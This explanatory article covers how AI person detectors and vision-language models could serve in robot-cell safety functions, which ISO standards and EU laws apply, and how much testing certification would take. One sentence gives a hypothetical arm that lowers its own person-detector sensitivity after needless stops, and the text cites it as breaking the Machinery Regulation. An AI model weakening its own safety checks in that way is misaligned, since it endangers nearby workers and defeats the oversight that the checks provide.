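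An "object" verdict partially releases the interlock, so if the VLM misses a hand, the arm can come closer to a person. The VLM was right about all 20 test images, but only ten contained a hand, and ten correct answers are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%. The researchers had also used the same images to choose the model and word the question. Their software counted an unreadable answer as "no hands" and kept using the last verdict if the VLM program crashed. A gate should treat both cases as "unknown" and keep the larger distance.

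A designer could get the arm past the box by letting the "object" verdict permit only movements that would be harmless if the verdict were wrong. For example, the arm might pass the box slowly and with too little force to injure a hand, while a conventional sensor enforces the speed limit. Deliveries would take longer than if the designer trusted the VLM fully, but a box left on the table would no longer stop them.

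## What do standards and law require of AI that judges a safety condition?

Law sets the requirements that a machine such as a robot cell must meet, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. Standards are mostly voluntary, but in the European Union, if a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### Standards for machine controls

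ISO 13849, the main standard for safety-related machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. Like a safety integrity level, each PL corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Designers choose the level based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. In the robot cell, an injury could be severe, people are in the zone only 1% of the time, and a fast arm leaves them little chance to escape. This combination requires PL d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

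The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, made PL d the default for a robot's safety functions and required a design in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition states the requirements for individual functions more explicitly.

ISO 14119, the guard standard that defines an interlock, also classifies switches by how they work and how hard it is to imitate the part that triggers them. Where a fence is practical, it can replace a condition that is hard to judge with an easy one. The interlock then checks that the guard is closed, which a switch can detect, although someone still has to make sure nobody is locked inside.

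Performance levels, like other measures of hardware failure, do not cover cases where a working camera fails to detect a person. ISO 21448 and IEC TS 62998 address those cases.

Two-legged robots fit these standards badly because cutting the power makes them fall. In 2025, ISO started work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively. For such a robot, "zone clear" has to include everywhere it could fall, and even a correct "stop" can hurt someone. The need for such a standard is growing quickly. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024 and that a forecast for 2026 is around 82,000. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that safety standards lag behind the technology and that researchers study them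 less than physical safety.

### Classifying AI by technology and role

None of these standards explains how to judge a neural network inside a safety function. The main guidance is ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/IEC TR 5469. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko.

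TR 5469 classifies an AI system in two ways. The usage level describes the AI's role. These are the levels, with examples from the robot cell:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network's "clear" verdict lets the arm start |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network checks the camera for a dirty lens and alerts a technician |
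| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions | An AI tool writes the gate's program (B1) or suggests test cases (B2) |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A VLM can stop the arm but not release it, and a laser scanner provides the required protection |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An AI on a separate computer sorts finished parts |

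The technology class describes how well engineers can check the AI. They can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II also requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known.

A short decision tree that compares three distances could be Class I, because an engineer can read and test every branch. A network trained only to find people in a fixed camera view could be Class II. Developers can't review its millions of weights one by one, but they can restrict the conditions of use, test it on labelled images and monitor it while it runs. A general-purpose VLM asked "Is the zone clear?" probably belongs in Class III for now, because just rewording the question can change its answer.

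The combination of role and technology matters more than either alone. The same VLM would be a very poor choice at level A1 but a reasonable one at level C, where a designer gives it one-way authority and the scanner still performs its full safety function. But the classes depend on whether adequate methods exist, so two companies can disagree about which class a network belongs in, and research can move the network from Class III to Class II.

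ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into a technical specification, TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing by the German standards body DIN, the first part contains requirements, and manufacturers are to use it with the existing functional safety standards. DIN still listed it as a project in May 2026. The second part gives guidance on the same subjects, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

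### "Zone clear" in the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Dealers can keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date.

One of the regulation's requirements closely resembles the robot arm's precondition. From each control position, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people must have time to leave or to prevent the start. The regulation also requires interlocked guards to be fail-safe, so that the machine stops or does not start if a component is missing or fails.

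The regulation sets no acceptable error rate for these requirements, so under a literal reading, a control system that misses one person in a million breaks the rule. However, where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible. Disputes over an AI detector are therefore likely to be about what other technology could have achieved in the same place.

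Further rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. They must stay within their defined task and movement space and be correctable at all times. They must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make that data available for one year. No machine may change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. An arm that lowered the sensitivity of its person detector after too many needless stops would break this rule.

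The decision records would help engineers trace a false permit, but their only legal purpose is to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation does not give an injured worker the right to see them.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for such systems built into machines. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to do these assessments, must examine the design, the individual machine or the manufacturer's quality system. For most other machinery, the manufacturer can assess its own product.

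The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers most person detectors, which do not change after training. Cristal Standards (2025), a company that writes about compliance, argues that trained models count because their behaviour evolved during training and remains hard to predict. The regulation's wording gives some support to the narrower reading, which excludes models that no longer change. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it reaches the market, and a fixed model has no such evolution.

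How much depends on this question varies with the way the detector is sold:

| | If a frozen model counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sold separately as a safety component | Notified body | Self-assessment, but only with harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements |
| Detector that the robot's manufacturer builds in | Notified body, for the detector only | Self-assessment |

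Separately sold devices that detect people are on a second list, which explains the condition in the top right cell. No harmonised standards on AI were available yet under the regulation in August 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by a French occupational safety organisation. The maker of a separate AI detector will therefore probably need a notified body under either reading. A robot manufacturer that builds in its own frozen detector may avoid one under the narrower reading, although a person the detector missed would be hurt just as badly.

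This is a strange result, because learning after sale is only one of the reasons for assessing AI.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, if the product must be assessed by an outside body. Under the original timetable, these duties would have applied to AI in machinery from 2 August 2027.

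The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed both the date and the place of the rules. The current timetable is:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus came into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
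| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in other regulated products, such as lifts, and equivalent rules for machinery must apply by then |

The Omnibus did not postpone the Machinery Regulation. Intertek, a testing company, stresses this to manufacturers. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, and a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms the January start date.

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, accuracy, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those developed for the AI Act. EUROGIP expects the change to spare manufacturers a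 second assessment of the same component, but adds that its effect depends on what the Commission writes.

The Omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component. AI now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used solely for convenience, automation or better performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that judges whether the zone is clear qualifies by its purpose alone. A VLM that only plans the arm's route is harder to classify. If a separate scanner stops the arm whatever the VLM plans, the VLM's failure arguably endangers nobody. An independent interlock can therefore simplify a manufacturer's legal position as well as make the machine safer.

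A safety component is still high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment, so the meaning of "self-evolving" also affects this classification. If a built-in frozen detector does not count as self-evolving, the Commission's new requirements probably would not apply to it either, since they are for high-risk systems.

European trade unions oppose the move. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows why. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, that nobody yet knows how fully its safeguards will carry over, and that standards cannot replace missing legal duties. They attribute the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

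Their concern about the content of the future rules is reasonable, because the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data. The "two-year limbo" they describe is less clearly a result of moving machinery out of the AI Act. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to August 2028 for all products of this kind, so machinery would have had to wait either way. The move itself would create a gap only if the Commission missed its deadline or wrote weaker rules.

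### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show by testing alone that an AI detector meets the limit for PL d, one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, the manufacturer needs a test so long that a detector exactly at the limit would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

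T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a limit of one per million hours, that is about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years for a single robot cell. A fleet of 342 cells could do it in a year of running day and night. The other performance levels require the following:

| Performance level | Upper limit (dangerous failures per million hours) | Hours needed with no failure | Hours needed with one failure |
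|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| b | 10 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| c | 3 | 1 million | 1.6 million |
| d | 1 | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| e | 0.1 | 30 million | 47 million |

Counting entries is more informative than counting hours, because the detector can't miss anyone while nobody is near the cell. At the robot cell's rate of one entry every 100 minutes, three million hours contain 1.8 million entries. The detector may miss at most one person in 600,000, and to pass the test it must detect the person in all 1.8 million entries. The test also needs an independent way of knowing that someone was there, because the detector's own records don't show the people it missed.

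Everyday measures of reliability are far less strict than a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Most of these would be harmless, but if the robot works around the clock, the limit allows only one dangerous failure in about 400 million movements.

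Makers of conventional safety devices usually avoid such tests by calculating failure rates from data on the parts, but no such data exist for calculating how often a neural network will miss a person.

Using two detectors can reduce the amount of testing, but only if their errors are independent. If each then misses one person in 775, both would miss the same person about once in 600,000 entries. A test of about 2,300 entries without a miss would support the one-in-775 figure for each detector, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether they miss the same people. Showing directly that they rarely fail together would again take 1.8 million entries. With a camera and a radar, a manufacturer could instead concentrate on testing the conditions in which both might fail.

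### When the model or the site changes

The three million hours are evidence about only one version of the detector. An updated network may miss people whom the old one found, so strictly speaking those hours don't count for it. A manufacturer that has kept the camera recordings and knows when people were present can run the new network on them, perhaps in a few days, instead of repeating the whole test. But the results will look too good if developers used those recordings to improve the network, and the recordings are less relevant if the camera or its mounting position has changed.

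The law sets a different threshold for starting again. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A digital change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a risk that requires additional protective measures. An update the manufacturer foresaw is therefore not a substantial modification, even if it invalidates most of the test evidence.

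The evidence is also weaker for a new site, because a fleet average can hide one bad location. Suppose 341 of the 342 cells never miss anyone, while the last one faces a west window and has a dangerous failure every 10,000 hours on average. That failure rate is a hundred times the limit for PL d. Yet that cell would have a 42% chance of getting through the year without a failure (e^(−0.876) ≈ 0.42), in which case the whole fleet would pass the test. A company that installs the detector in a new building therefore has to check that the light, camera angle, clothing and traffic there resemble those in the test.

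### The dispute over certifying AI

Some safety specialists conclude that AI does not belong in the safety function. In *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), a contributed article in the trade magazine EHS Today, Michael Bearman accepts that AI can make warehouses more efficient but argues that it should not be responsible for keeping people safe.

The testing burden is a strong argument for keeping AI out of the safety function, at least where a scanner or a fence is enough. The argument is weaker for a humanoid robot that carries boxes through a busy warehouse, because the robot has no fence and a scanner that treats every pallet as a person would stop it constantly. Without AI in the safety function, the operator would have to accept a slower robot, redesign the workplace or not use the robot there.

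Other companies are trying to make AI perception certifiable. In June 2026, the chip company Nvidia announced Halos for Robotics. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) describes it as a framework for building, testing and managing safe robots. The framework includes an industrial computer, a device that connects sensors to it, and an operating system with safety functions. Other applications use cameras outside the robot to extend what it can perceive, and AI agents to adjust its behaviour. The first user is Agility Robotics, whose humanoid robots work for customers such as Amazon and Toyota's Canadian factories.

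Nvidia also runs an accredited inspection laboratory that helps companies prepare for certification by outside bodies, including TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions. Engineers can assess an interlock's computer and operating system with established functional safety methods, but a certificate for these would not show how often the network running on them misses a person.

Both positions serve some companies' commercial interests. Manufacturers of light curtains and laser scanners benefit if the rules require a conventional sensor in every cell. Nvidia sells the computers on which AI perception runs, and Agility can sell more robots if they are allowed to work without fences. Certification companies earn fees from either approach, and more from a new technology that needs a long assessment. Intertek's advice to start on a safety case now is sensible with the January deadline so close,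 but Intertek also sells the services that companies would need to follow it.

None of these interests makes the arguments wrong, and the two sides could test their disagreement. A supplier of AI perception could publish how many entries it tested, how many people the detector missed, how it confirmed that they were there, and which sites and versions the figures cover. A sceptic could state an acceptable miss rate and apply the same standard to the scanner that the AI would replace.
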